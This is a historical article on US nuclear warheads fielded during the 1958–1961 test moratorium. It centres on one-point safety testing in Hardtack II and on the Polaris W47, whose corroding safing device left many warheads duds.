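# US nuclear warheads fielded with unresolved safety and reliability flaws during the 1958–1961 test moratorium

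## What is one-point safety, and what did the 1958 test halt take away?

The United States carried out no nuclear test explosions from 31 October 1958 until September 1961. The Soviet Union joined this moratorium after two further tests in November 1958. American plants kept building nuclear warheads during the moratorium, and the armed forces kept deploying them. A few of the new designs had faults that might have caused a nuclear explosion in an accident. Others were liable to be duds, warheads that would fail to give a useful nuclear yield when fired as intended. The best-known case is the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, which entered service with a safety device that later disabled it. Weapon designers knew about some of the faults but could not resolve them without a test, and nobody had noticed the others.

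The first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, is a fission bomb called the primary. In the primary, chemical high explosive compresses plutonium or enriched uranium until a runaway chain reaction starts, and the energy from that reaction sets off the rest of the weapon. Most of the safety problem lies in the primary because the explosive and the fissile material sit close together there.

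### From separate parts to sealed weapons

The first American bombs were safe in peacetime because their fissile material was kept separately, in a removable capsule. Without the capsule, a fire or crash could detonate the bomb's explosive but could not produce a nuclear yield. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001), a retired safety engineer, called this control "absolute, not probabilistic". His one exception was deliberate misuse, which would still have required getting the capsule from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that kept it.

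Bomber crews at first inserted the capsule by hand on the way to the target and removed it before landing if they turned back. In 1952 aircraft began to carry nuclear weapons externally, where nobody could reach them in flight, so an electric motor took over the job. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), a report to Congress, pointed out that the motor could run by accident.

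Separation also made bombs slow to prepare. Readying a bomb of the late 1940s for a strike took many hours, according to Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961). Sandia engineered the electrical and arming systems of American weapons, and wrote the report with Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts. Planners could accept the delay while they expected plenty of warning before a war, but by the mid-1950s they no longer did. The stockpile, meaning all warheads accepted for military use, whether deployed or stored, had also grown too big for constant maintenance. The services wanted "wooden bombs", weapons that could sit untouched and then be ready within minutes.

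Concerns about weight and efficiency were also pushing warhead design in this direction. The primaries of the earliest hydrogen bombs hardly differed from ordinary fission bombs. They used fissile material inefficiently, and the complete weapons were so heavy that they strained bombers and were poorly suited to missiles. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a Los Alamos history (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), describes the solution, the boosted primary. Inside it, a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, undergoes fusion and releases many neutrons, which cause much more fission. The fusion itself adds very little energy, but the extra fission allows a smaller and lighter primary for a given yield. Designers first tested the idea in 1955 and turned it into practical weapons in a test series the next year. The United States then set the payloads of the small ballistic missiles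 it would deploy in the 1960s largely by projecting what this very new technology would make possible.

In the new weapons, the fissile material went inside the high explosive at the factory and stayed there. Engineers called them sealed-pit weapons, the pit being the part of the primary that holds the plutonium. According to Kidder, designers abandoned separable parts in 1957. Thorn and Westervelt explained that keeping the explosive and the fissile material apart mechanically was now difficult, and for some designs impossible. Mechanical separation also worked against the small size and low weight that boosting was meant to achieve.

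Meanwhile the weapons were more exposed to accidents than before. Sandia Corporation listed bombs on airborne alert, bombs on ground alert and missiles ready to fire, some of them held by allied forces. Its table of accidents includes a bomb that fell from a B-47 over South Carolina in 1958 because of human error. The bomb's high explosive detonated and damaged civilian property. The same year a B-47 caught fire on take-off from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas and crashed, and the explosive in its weapon also detonated. No accident released any nuclear energy, but most of that record came from weapons with separate capsules, so it was weak evidence about sealed ones.

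### What counts as safe

With the parts no longer separate, safety had to depend on how the assembled primary behaved in an accident. One-point safety means that accidentally detonating the high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. The standard considers a single point because a bullet, a fire or a hard landing will most likely start the explosive burning or detonating in one place, whereas the weapon's own firing system starts it in the way needed to compress the fissile material properly. Stevens acknowledged that an accident could in principle start a detonation at two or more points at once, but specialists agreed that the chance was small enough to disregard.

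Under the guidelines that Sandia Corporation described in October 1961, a "significant" nuclear yield was any yield greater than that of four pounds of high explosive. That is a very strict limit for a nuclear weapon, since it allows the fission reaction to add only slightly to the chemical explosion. A one-point-safe warhead whose explosive detonates will still scatter plutonium over the surroundings, and Kidder treated preventing this as a separate problem with separate remedies.

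According to Kidder, the rule that a detonation at one point must have less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent dates to 1968. Before that, according to a review cited by Stevens, military requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons set the acceptable risk of an accidental nuclear detonation at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The designers of the 1958 warheads had the yield limit and these looser odds, so it would be wrong to fault them for missing the one-in-a-million standard.

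A designer could meet the requirement by making the primary itself inherently one-point safe or by using mechanical safing, a physical device that prevents a nuclear yield until it moves or withdraws during arming. Los Alamos had used an early version of mechanical safing in the 1950s, a piece of inert material that stayed in the weapon until the bomber had taken off. Sandia Corporation noted that with an inherently one-point-safe primary, engineers only had to prevent accidental electrical arming, but if one-point safety depended on a device, they also had to keep the device from operating too early. Once it has operated, a detonation at one point could produce a nuclear yield.

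Thorn and Westervelt called mechanical safing "very undesirable", but Kidder thought it might in some cases be the safer choice. Inherent one-point safety gives no protection if all the detonators fire together by accident, since the warhead then works as designed. The right kind of safing device protects against that accident as well. The two views are less opposed than they look, because Kidder was comparing levels of safety, while Thorn and Westervelt were writing about what could be done with particular warheads already in production. Mechanical safing still has a drawback on either view, because a device that must stay in place through a plane crash must also move out of the way without fail when somebody fires the weapon.

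A warhead must not explode by accident, must work when fired, and must still work after years in storage. Weapon engineers call the first requirement safety and the second reliability, and they accepted very different odds for the two. Los Alamos's first reliability goal was fewer than two failures in 100,000 uses, because in the 1940s there was fissile material for only a few bombs. In the early 1950s, with more material in prospect, a committee relaxed the goal to one failure in a hundred. The committee also found, according to Stevens, that only use in war could verify a nuclear weapon's reliability. In this history, verification means establishing by test or sound analysis that a warhead is safe and works, not the monitoring of treaties.

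Ageing is a reliability problem. Metals corrode, and plastics, adhesives and explosives deteriorate. Kidder gave the example of the W68, a later submarine warhead whose high explosive broke down so badly that the United States had to rebuild every one, although its safety had not suffered. Safety faults are generally present in the design from the beginning, even if they are found much later. A warhead that fails the one-point requirement would have failed it when new, and years of storage without problems are no evidence that it would pass.

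### Why only a nuclear test would do

When a primary fires as intended, the explosive squeezes the fissile material evenly, and a fairly simple calculation can follow what happens. A detonation that starts at one point travels around and through the assembly, pushing harder and earlier on one side, so the calculation has to follow it in three dimensions while tracking the neutrons. Thorn and Westervelt stated that the computers of the time could not do this. The physical models were also inadequate, partly because physicists had poor data on how the fissile metals behave under such pressures. Experiments without fissile material could not make up for these limitations.

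The calculation was far out of reach in 1958. By Kidder's account, moderately faithful three-dimensional simulations arrived only around 1988, and in 1991 he still considered them too crude to certify that a warhead was one-point safe. Laboratories used them to identify the likely worst point for a detonation to start, then carried out a nuclear test to determine whether the warhead was safe.

To prove that a design was one-point safe, experimenters ran a nuclear test in which they deliberately detonated the explosive at one point. A safe design produced essentially no nuclear yield, but an unsafe one could produce a yield equivalent to tons of high explosive, and even one ton is about five hundred times the four-pound limit. A possible alternative was the hydronuclear experiment, which uses too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion, but in early 1958 it was still a design under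 study.

Safety tests took up a large part of the programme. Los Alamos carried out 29 tests of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, and more than a third were safety tests. A bad result sometimes led to many additional development tests. Changing a primary to make it safer may leave it too weak to set off the rest of the weapon, so the new version needs a full test as well. The halt therefore removed the means of finding one-point problems and, in most cases, of showing that a fix worked. The final series before the halt, in September and October 1958, went almost entirely to one-point safety and was only partly successful.

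### What stopped and what did not

The moratorium grew out of separate public promises made during negotiations over a permanent test ban, and was never a treaty. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt at the end of March 1958, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be policed. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to withhold US tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Talks would open on 31 October, which gave the laboratories ten weeks' notice. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, noted that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all held last-minute tests in September and October.

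The Americans and the British stopped testing on 31 October, with the American series unfinished. The Soviet Union then fired two more shots. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". In 1959 he extended the halt to the end of the year. Time magazine reported that he did so over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose main worry was research on compact weapons.

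After that, the halt had no end date. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on 29 December that the United States would consider itself free to test from the new year but would give notice before it did. A few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first. Both sides refrained for another twenty months, bound only by these statements. A weapon designer with an open safety question could not know when, or whether, testing would resume.

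The moratorium ended because the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The White House (1961) declared the moratorium over. Kennedy (1961) ordered American tests to resume on 5 September, in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, and the first took place underground in Nevada on 15 September.

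None of these promises limited production. Eisenhower had said in August 1958 that a test suspension was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament or a limitation of armament", and in December 1959 he said that weapon research, development and laboratory experiments would continue. Factories sped up production during the moratorium. The yearly totals below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*.

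| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Weapons built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5,543 | 2,232 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 2,619 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 7,088 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 7,178 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 5,162 |

Between 1959 and 1961 the United States built 19,428 nuclear weapons, more than twice as many as in all the earlier years since 1945. Some of the 1961 weapons were built after testing resumed. The total covers every type of weapon, so it doesn't show how many had doubtful primaries.

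## Why were new warheads needed by fixed dates?

In the late 1950s the armed services were building missiles and submarines on a schedule, and each new weapon needed a warhead by the day the rest of it was ready. President Eisenhower added another deadline in August 1958 when he announced the end of testing. Polaris best shows how a delivery date came about, because the Navy chose the size of the missile before anybody had built a warhead light enough for it.

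### A missile sized for a future warhead

At the start of 1955 the Navy had no ballistic missile and no agreed role in developing one. According to *SLBM*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the division of nuclear roles among the services had given intercontinental missiles to the Air Force and a 1,500-nautical-mile missile to the Army. That year a committee under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended considering the shorter-range missile for use at sea as well as on land. The Navy asked to join the Air Force's programme, but the Air Force discouraged it because a sea-based version would need too many changes. The Army was more willing, and the Navy became a partner in its Jupiter missile.

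Jupiter was poorly suited to ships because it burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous and awkward to store on board. The submarine version was not due for evaluation until January 1965. In 1956 Lockheed proposed a solid-fuel version called Jupiter-S, designed around the heavy warheads and guidance equipment of the time. An 8,500-ton submarine could have carried only four of these missiles. The Naval Submarine League pointed out that the submarine would also have had to surface to fire them.

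The solution came from Project Nobska, a study of anti-submarine warfare that the Navy sponsored that summer at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found the laboratory, told the study on 18 July 1956 that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. When somebody asked whether this applied to the Navy's missile, he answered, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" *The Polaris program* says he had committed the laboratory to a warhead "well beyond proven capability".

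Accounts differ on how big a step this was. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the promised warhead as less than one-tenth the size of any such weapon then existing, while the Naval Submarine League wrote of cutting the weight of a megaton warhead by almost a factor of three. Carson Mark of Los Alamos doubted Teller's yield figure, according to *NWAS Polaris Part 1* on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, but the Navy could have accepted the lower yield, while it had much less flexibility on weight.

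On 4 September 1956 the Navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, received estimates for a missile weighing less than a fifth as much as Jupiter-S. The warhead for it did not yet exist, but Burke asked the Atomic Energy Commission to certify Teller's projection, and on 27 September, according to FAS, the commission gave it unconditional support. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the Navy's missile office, told the Secretary of Defense that switching to the lighter missile would save more than $50 million. On 8 December the Secretary authorised Polaris and ended the Navy's part in Jupiter.

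A government record supports this sequence. In May 1960 Herbert York of the Defense Department, Livermore's first director, summarised the history of American missiles for the president and his senior advisers. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960), York explained that by the summer of 1956 rising yields for a given size of warhead had made it possible for a missile four-tenths the size of Jupiter to deliver the required payload.

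From then on the rest of the system depended on the forecast. A heavier warhead would shorten the missile's range, so the submarine would have to patrol closer to its targets. Enlarging the missile to recover the range would require new launch tubes and probably mean fewer missiles in each boat. Even a change of shape would have caused trouble. William Holaday explained in *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting* that the re-entry body, the part that survives the fall back through the atmosphere, formed part of the warhead's casing. Raborn's office was developing the missile, launcher, guidance and fire control at the same time as the submarine, so it had to commit to each of them early. If the warhead had come late, the Navy would have had finished submarines without usable missiles.

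Polaris could not easily have taken a warhead heavier than expected, but other missile programmes had more slack. Holaday, the Defense Department's director of guided missiles, told the council that its planners had based Jupiter and the Air Force's similar missile, Thor, on conservative performance figures so that they could enter service early. The Soviet missile had even more slack. According to the intelligence briefing that followed York's, Soviet designers chose a very large rocket because their first thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, was so bulky. They had already fixed the rocket's design when they tested a smaller device in 1955, so the missile was oversized and could easily have carried a heavier warhead than expected.

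### How 1963 became October 1960

The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began a joint feasibility study of the Polaris warhead as soon as the missile program was official. Livermore took part eagerly and was assigned to develop the warhead in August 1957. According to Livermore, the original plan was for the missile to enter service in 1963 and reach full capability by 1965. This fits a study from the beginning of 1957, in which the Naval Warfare Analysis Group discussed what a small submarine force could contribute to the requirements of 1963–65. The group also considered putting the missiles on surface ships as a stopgap if pressure grew for an earlier deployment.

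That pressure began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 5 December a Department of Defense liaison committee noted that two devices in Operation Hardtack, the Pacific test series planned for 1958, were steps towards the Polaris warhead (Department of Defense, 1957). Later that month the department accelerated the missile's development. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy gave October 1960 as the estimated date for the first complete submarine and its missiles.

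The department did not yet know whether the warhead could meet this date. On 2 January 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss (1958), in *Development of Polaris Missile System*, told the Deputy Secretary of Defense that the commission had only begun to examine whether it could meet the schedule he was requesting. It also had to find out how a faster Polaris warhead would affect other weapons. As a first step, Strauss was changing the plans for the Hardtack tests. An Atomic Energy Commission paper on the 1958 tests confirms that staff had added some shots and dropped others mainly because of the Polaris acceleration. The commission was therefore changing its tests to suit the new date months before anybody knew when testing would stop.

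Holaday attributed the acceleration to successful tests of rocket motors, launching methods and other components, and to a demonstration that the warhead design was feasible. Those results probably made the earlier date look achievable, but Sputnik is a more convincing reason for wanting it, because it can also explain why other missile programmes sped up. McElroy reported that the department had accelerated every ballistic missile programme except Titan, an intercontinental missile, and progress on Polaris components cannot account for the changes to the others.

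Under the new plan the Navy would have its first missile submarine in October 1960 and two more by July 1961. By the time of another briefing, *Presentation to the NSC by Holaday*, the approved programme had grown to five boats, with one to follow another about every quarter. The chemist George Kistiakowsky warned in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that the early missiles might be less reliable than enthusiasts expected. He was concerned about the novel features of the solid-fuel engines, not the warhead.

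The submarine *George Washington* successfully launched a Polaris missile on 20 July 1960 and went to sea with sixteen armed missiles on 15 November, a few weeks behind the accelerated date. Livermore's history calls this five years ahead of schedule. That is true relative to the original date for full capability, but it was closer to three years ahead of the planned start of service. When the submarine sailed, the United States had gone just over two years without a nuclear test.

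### Rivals abroad and at home

US officials were alarmed about Soviet missiles before Sputnik. In a September 1955 decision, quoted in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960), the National Security Council warned of the gravest repercussions if the Soviet Union fielded an intercontinental missile substantially before the United States. It gave the American programme priority over all others. Part of the urgency came from a late start. At a meeting in 1960, York explained that the United States had not hurried in the early years because it had bombers based within reach of Soviet targets. Eisenhower's view at the meeting was that the country had virtually lost the years from 1945 to 1953.

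Competition among the American services had more influence on which missiles the country built. York considered Thor and Jupiter practically the same missile. Eisenhower recalled that the Secretary of Defense was supposed to choose between them within six months and then asked for another year. Both eventually went into production. The Navy's Polaris competed with Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based solid-fuel missile. *Cost Effectiveness Comparison*, a study written after Polaris had entered service, recommended Polaris over Minuteman as the country's primary strategic missile. The first advantage it listed was that Polaris was "operational now". Fielding Polaris early therefore helped the Navy compete with the Air Force as well as counter the Soviet Union.

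The two weapon laboratories had been on bad terms from the start. *Nuclear Testing and Fallout Programs at the University of California* describes how Livermore opened in 1952 after a campaign by Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. By Los Alamos's own account, its scientists resented the newcomers and were gleeful when Livermore's first two nuclear tests failed. Livermore made its name with the small thermonuclear warhead. In her doctoral thesis *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis traced the laboratories' different strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab" and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

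Under that rule, Los Alamos and Livermore competed for assignments rather than racing to build the same warhead. Livermore, the younger laboratory, had more to gain from promising something new. Los Alamos took only a token part in the Polaris feasibility study, and once Livermore had the assignment, the Navy was relying on it to deliver the warhead.

Soviet competition best explains the October 1960 date, because the acceleration came soon after Sputnik and covered nearly every missile. The Navy's position among the services explains why it wanted its own missile, and Livermore's own position explains why it was ready to promise the warhead. None of this establishes whether these pressures caused the faults.

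### Ten weeks in Nevada

In November 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission was planning only two or three small underground tests in Nevada for the following autumn, after the Pacific series. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes most fully how this plan grew. William Ogle, a senior Los Alamos test scientist, took part in the events and later interviewed more than seventy of the people involved.

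The laboratories were busy in the Pacific for most of 1958. Los Alamos planned a few one-point safety shots in Nevada, some of them underground because a December 1957 safety shot had caused an outcry over fallout on Los Angeles. In May, General Alfred Starbird, who directed the commission's weapons work, worried that speeding up too many tests would make the United States seem too eager for a moratorium.

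By June one of the commissioners, the chemist Willard Libby, was unhappy with the Pacific results. He thought some of the disappointments happened because the laboratories were not properly studying data from earlier experiments. But because this might be the last series, he also thought they should carry out every test they considered important. In early August the Nevada plan was still for a handful of small shots beginning in mid-September.

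Eisenhower announced the halt on 22 August. The same day, Starbird telephoned the laboratories to ask what they could test before 31 October and issued a new plan. It allowed for up to nine small nuclear tests and seven one-point safety tests in Nevada, and probably one more shot in the Pacific. He told the laboratories to fire as many relevant shots as they could and to postpone research, development and production where necessary.

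On 28 August Eisenhower approved the enlarged Nevada series, now called Hardtack II, but refused any further Pacific tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* states that he had resisted approving it until then to protect the disarmament talks. Ogle dated Eisenhower's approval of the smaller version to June, so the August decision was probably about the expansion.

Because of the refusal, Los Alamos could not carry out its test of the W38, a warhead for intercontinental missiles. The commission had just assigned the warhead to Los Alamos, a decision Livermore still disputed. Livermore later took it over, and it entered the stockpile in 1961–62. According to Ogle, nobody tested it before its retirement in 1965.

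Hardtack II began on 12 September and grew to 37 detonations in seven weeks. Crews fired devices under balloons, on towers, on the ground, in tunnels and in shafts, and the rival laboratories sometimes traded firing sites to save time. *Operation Hardtack II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982) classes 19 of the shots as weapons tests and 18 as safety experiments, with each laboratory sponsoring nine of the latter. The weapons tests measured the yield and efficiency of new devices, and two also exposed military equipment and animals to small explosions.

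By these numbers, safety was the largest single purpose of the series but accounted for only about half the shots. Thorn and Westervelt state that the series went almost entirely to one-point safety. Some of the weapons tests may have checked whether a primary changed for safety still worked, which would bring the numbers closer to their statement, but the official list of shots does not show which warhead each device belonged to.

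The yields show how much trouble the laboratories were in. In the safety experiments they were aiming to stay below the four-pound limit on nuclear yield. The figures that Ponton and colleagues give for the 18 experiments fall into these groups:

| Nuclear yield, in tons of high explosive | Safety experiments |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 7 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 3 |
| Recorded only as "slight" | 1 |
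| None measurable | 3 |

Fourteen of the experiments exceeded the limit by a factor of a hundred or more. The largest, Neptune on 14 October, reached 115 tons. A laboratory could fire several versions of one design, including versions it never meant to build, so these fourteen results do not mean there were fourteen unsafe warheads. Results improved towards the end. Only one of the first ten experiments, the one with the "slight" yield, came in below a ton, compared with six of the last eight. Designers may have been correcting primaries as they went, or may have left the easier cases until last.

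The final shot, Adams, was due on the afternoon of 30 October, but the weather would have carried a damaging blast wave towards Las Vegas. At eleven that night conditions looked better, and the crew rescheduled the test for half past eleven. Then the weather changed again, delaying the test until two in the morning at the earliest. The device was still hanging from its balloon when Starbird consulted the State Department. He cancelled the test after learning that the Geneva talks would open a few hours later.

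By then, some primaries, including the W47's, had failed their safety tests. Other designs had already worked at full yield and now appeared safe, although some of those safety results turned out to be misleading. The Navy did not fire a Polaris missile with a live warhead until May 1962. The laboratories had expected to return to Nevada in the spring of 1959 for about fifteen more shots that Starbird had planned. He told them to be ready to revive that series at any time.

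On 28 October, amid signs that the Soviet Union might keep testing, Starbird asked the laboratories what they could do after the deadline. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, came "close to rebellion", in Ogle's words, and replied that it was time to stop for a while and survey the situation.

Bradbury and Teller also disagreed about whether the moratorium would forbid one-point safety shots. Teller argued that these were not nuclear tests, and Starbird agreed but thought they would need the president's approval. Bradbury objected that a safety shot with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium, and that observers could not tell it from any other explosion. Bradbury and Teller had not settled this when testing stopped, so designers with an unsafe primary did not know whether they could test a repair, even with a small shot.

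## How did the Polaris W47 enter service with a safety device that later disabled it?

When American testing stopped on 31 October 1958, Livermore had two years left to deliver the W47, and the warhead's primary had failed its safety test. The laboratory could not test a repair, so it kept the primary and added a mechanical safing device. The device made the warhead one-point safe, and the W47 went to sea in November 1960. Over the following years the device corroded, and in many warheads it no longer moved fully out of the way during arming, which made those warheads duds.

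### The failed safety test

The fullest official account is *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987), in which three Livermore managers, Miller, Brown and Alonso, answered congressmen who had asked whether past warhead problems proved a need for nuclear tests. The managers thought the problems did, and the W47 was one of their main examples. They acknowledged that before the moratorium the laboratory had been "unable to make the W47 inherently one-point safe", but did not say how badly the primary had failed.

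Later histories put the yield at about 100 tons and identify the shot as Neptune, the 115-ton safety experiment of 14 October 1958. The official list by Ponton and colleagues confirms Neptune's date and yield but not the warhead, so the link to the W47 is likely but depends on the later histories.

That yield is more than 50,000 times the four-pound limit. Neptune may have used a version of the primary that Livermore never meant to build, so a finished W47 might not have produced the same yield in an accident. The test still shows how unsafe a primary of this kind could be. An explosion of that size in a submarine at its pier would have destroyed the boat and killed people well beyond it.

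Livermore had sixteen days of testing left after Neptune. According to Miller and colleagues, it still had no inherently safe version of the warhead when the moratorium began.

### Why Livermore chose a device

Livermore could have kept changing the primary, but it would have needed one test to show that the new version was safe and another to show that it still set off the rest of the weapon. The moratorium ruled out both. Waiting for testing to resume was also difficult, because nobody knew when that would happen and the Navy was already building the submarines.

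A safing device avoided most of this. The nuclear design could stay close to the one Livermore had already tested, because the device would be out of the way by the time the warhead fired. The remaining problem was mechanical, so engineers could work on it without a nuclear explosion, by building the mechanism and operating it repeatedly to see whether it jammed.

Miller and colleagues pointed out that other weapons had used such devices successfully, and that a few still did in 1987. The W47's designers, they wrote, "had every confidence that the weapon would meet its intended mission". This is plausible, although it is a recollection by Livermore's own managers, nearly thirty years later, in a report defending nuclear testing. The designers knew that the bare primary was unsafe and had chosen a known kind of remedy, and there is no sign in the published record that they expected the device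 to corrode.

The designers knew they were adding a part that had to work. The device supplied one-point safety, but any failure to withdraw would reduce reliability. A warhead with such a device works only if the device withdraws and everything else functions, so the two probabilities multiply. If each is 99 per cent, the warhead works about 98 per cent of the time. But if the device withdraws in only a quarter of the warheads, at most a quarter will work, however good the rest of the design is.

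### Keeping the device in place until launch

A safing device can also fail by moving too soon, which removes the warhead's one-point safety. Sandia Corporation described the consequences in October 1961, almost a year after the first Polaris submarine went to sea.

The usual rule for preventing accidental arming was "two-point arming". It required at least two independently derived arming functions, so that one fault or one stray signal could not arm the weapon. Engineers had mainly applied the rule to the electrical arming of inherently one-point-safe weapons. Sandia Corporation concluded that for a weapon like the W47 the rule would have to cover the safing device as well. What engineers had to prevent depended on how the weapon got its safety:

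| Source of safety | What must not happen by accident |
|---|---|
| The primary is inherently one-point safe | Electrical arming |
| A device makes the primary one-point safe | Electrical arming, or early operation of the device |
| A device prevents a nuclear yield even if all the detonators fire | Early operation of the device |

The W47 belongs in the middle row, as far as the published record shows, because Miller and colleagues credited its device only with one-point safety. This is the most demanding of the three cases. If a technician connected the wrong cable and the safing device operated while the warhead stayed electrically unarmed, the W47 would lose its protection, possibly without anybody noticing. An inherently safe warhead has no such device to lose, so after the same mistake it could still burn or crash without a significant nuclear yield.

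Sandia Corporation called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. Its examples of human error included troubleshooting with improvised equipment, connecting cables wrongly and brushing against a switch. It also warned of "sneak circuits", in which individually safe parts interact dangerously. No single group could easily understand a whole weapon system in enough detail to find them all.

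The report described several ways to reduce the chance of a safing device operating too early. Designers could put components between the device and any source of energy, and make each component respond to a different condition. They could require a signal much stronger than any likely stray one, or several signals in a set order. They could also take the energy or the signal from something that happens only in real use, such as launch acceleration. These measures also add conditions that must be met before the device will move at all, although careful engineering can keep that drawback small.

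Another of Sandia Corporation's principles was that a failed component should leave a weapon safe rather than armed. The W47's mechanism met that standard when it later failed, because a device that jams in place keeps the warhead from exploding in an accident, but also when someone fires it. Miller and colleagues report nothing to suggest that the corroded warheads had become more dangerous to the submarine's crew.

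### The W47 at sea

The *George Washington* took sixteen missiles to sea, each carrying one W47. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994) lists a yield of 600 kilotons for the first Polaris model, the A-1, and 800 kilotons for the A-2, which followed in 1962. Other published lists put the later W47 at more than a megaton. At 600 kilotons, the first version fell well short of the megaton that Teller had forecast at Woods Hole, so Carson Mark's doubts about the yield were reasonable.

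The Navy was pleased with the warhead. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in March 1961, before testing resumed, the Navy gave its Distinguished Public Service Award to Teller and to Harold Brown, who had been responsible for the warhead's second stage. It also gave the laboratory a Certificate of Merit.

According to some lists of American warheads, factories built 300 W47s of a preliminary type between April and June 1960, and all 300 left the stockpile that June because of doubts about their reliability. The lists do not explain those doubts, and an early production run can be withdrawn simply because a better version is ready. Miller and colleagues mention no such withdrawal, and the claim should count as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the withdrawal probably had little to do with the later corrosion, since the warheads were at most a few months old. The Navy would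 also have needed replacements before the *George Washington* sailed.

According to the same lists, about 1,060 W47s followed, but no more than 300 were ever in service at once, supposedly because so many were faulty. That inference is weak because 300 warheads are enough to arm eighteen submarines with sixteen missiles each. The limit may reflect the number of submarines that carried the W47 at least as much as the number of faulty warheads.

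### The live shot of May 1962

In the Frigate Bird test on 6 May 1962, the submerged submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 towards Christmas Island in the Pacific. The warhead flew about 1,000 miles and exploded at 11,000 feet. Livermore's history describes the shot as a complete operational test of the system and the missile as an A-1 from the stockpile. Other accounts describe the missile as an A-2.

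Before the Frigate Bird test, the Navy had tested the missile only without a live warhead, and Livermore had tested nuclear devices separately. Nobody had shown that a W47 could survive launch, flight and reentry, arm itself on the way and then explode. The test showed that at least one W47, including its safing device, could do so.

How much the shot showed about the other warheads was disputed. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, controversy continued after the shot, partly because it emerged that the warhead had been modified beforehand. If the modifications touched the arming system, or if technicians checked the warhead more carefully than usual while making them, it was a poor sample of the warheads on patrol. The modifications would matter much less if they only added instruments.

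One success would have been weak evidence of a reliable stockpile even if the warhead had been picked at random. A random shot would be certain to succeed if every warhead worked, but it would also have an even chance if half were duds, so a success only doubles the odds of the first case relative to the second. The oldest W47s were also only about two years old in May 1962, and the dud problem grew as warheads aged, so a success that month did not rule out many duds a few years later.

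### Corrosion in the safing mechanism

According to Miller and colleagues, chemical corrosion affected the W47's safing mechanism. When technicians examined a sample of warheads, the mechanism would not fully complete its arming operation in many of them. The laboratory concluded that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged.

Inspectors found the fault without a nuclear test, by opening sealed warheads and operating the safety device. They had to do this because the device must stay still until launch, so nothing during a patrol would show that it had seized. Miller and colleagues argued that most stockpile problems had come to light through nuclear testing, but they credited a nuclear test with revealing only one of the W47's problems, and it was a different fault.

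Miller and colleagues gave no percentage. Later histories often put the share of duds at 50 to 75 per cent, and according to one, three-quarters of the higher-yield W47s were unusable in 1966. The official wording, "a large fraction", fits these figures but could equally mean a third. No publicly available official account confirms them. They may also mix different dates, and because the share of duds rose as the warheads aged, no single figure can describe their whole service.

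Any such estimate also depends on how many warheads the inspectors opened, which Miller and colleagues did not report. If the inspectors had opened eight and found six stuck, the best estimate for the whole stockpile would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 97 per cent. A larger sample would narrow this range if it included warheads of different ages.

The journalist Eric Schlosser gave a harsher account in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents and safety. He placed the trouble in the mid-1960s and wrote that confidence in the warhead had almost disappeared. He also wrote that Livermore angered the Navy by spending four years trying and failing to repair the mechanism. Miller and colleagues wrote only that the problem did not lend itself to "a viable engineering solution". The two accounts agree on the outcome, but Livermore's managers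 had little reason to dwell on the years of effort or the Navy's anger in a report to Congress. Livermore's own short history of Polaris omits the safing fault.

### What the duds would have meant for one submarine

The table below shows what the unconfirmed 50 and 75 per cent figures would have meant for one submarine, which carried sixteen missiles with one warhead each. The chance in the last column assumes that warheads fail independently. The first row uses a committee's goal from the early 1950s of one failure in a hundred.

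| Share of duds | Working warheads, on average | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 8 | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 75% | 4 | About 1 in 100 |

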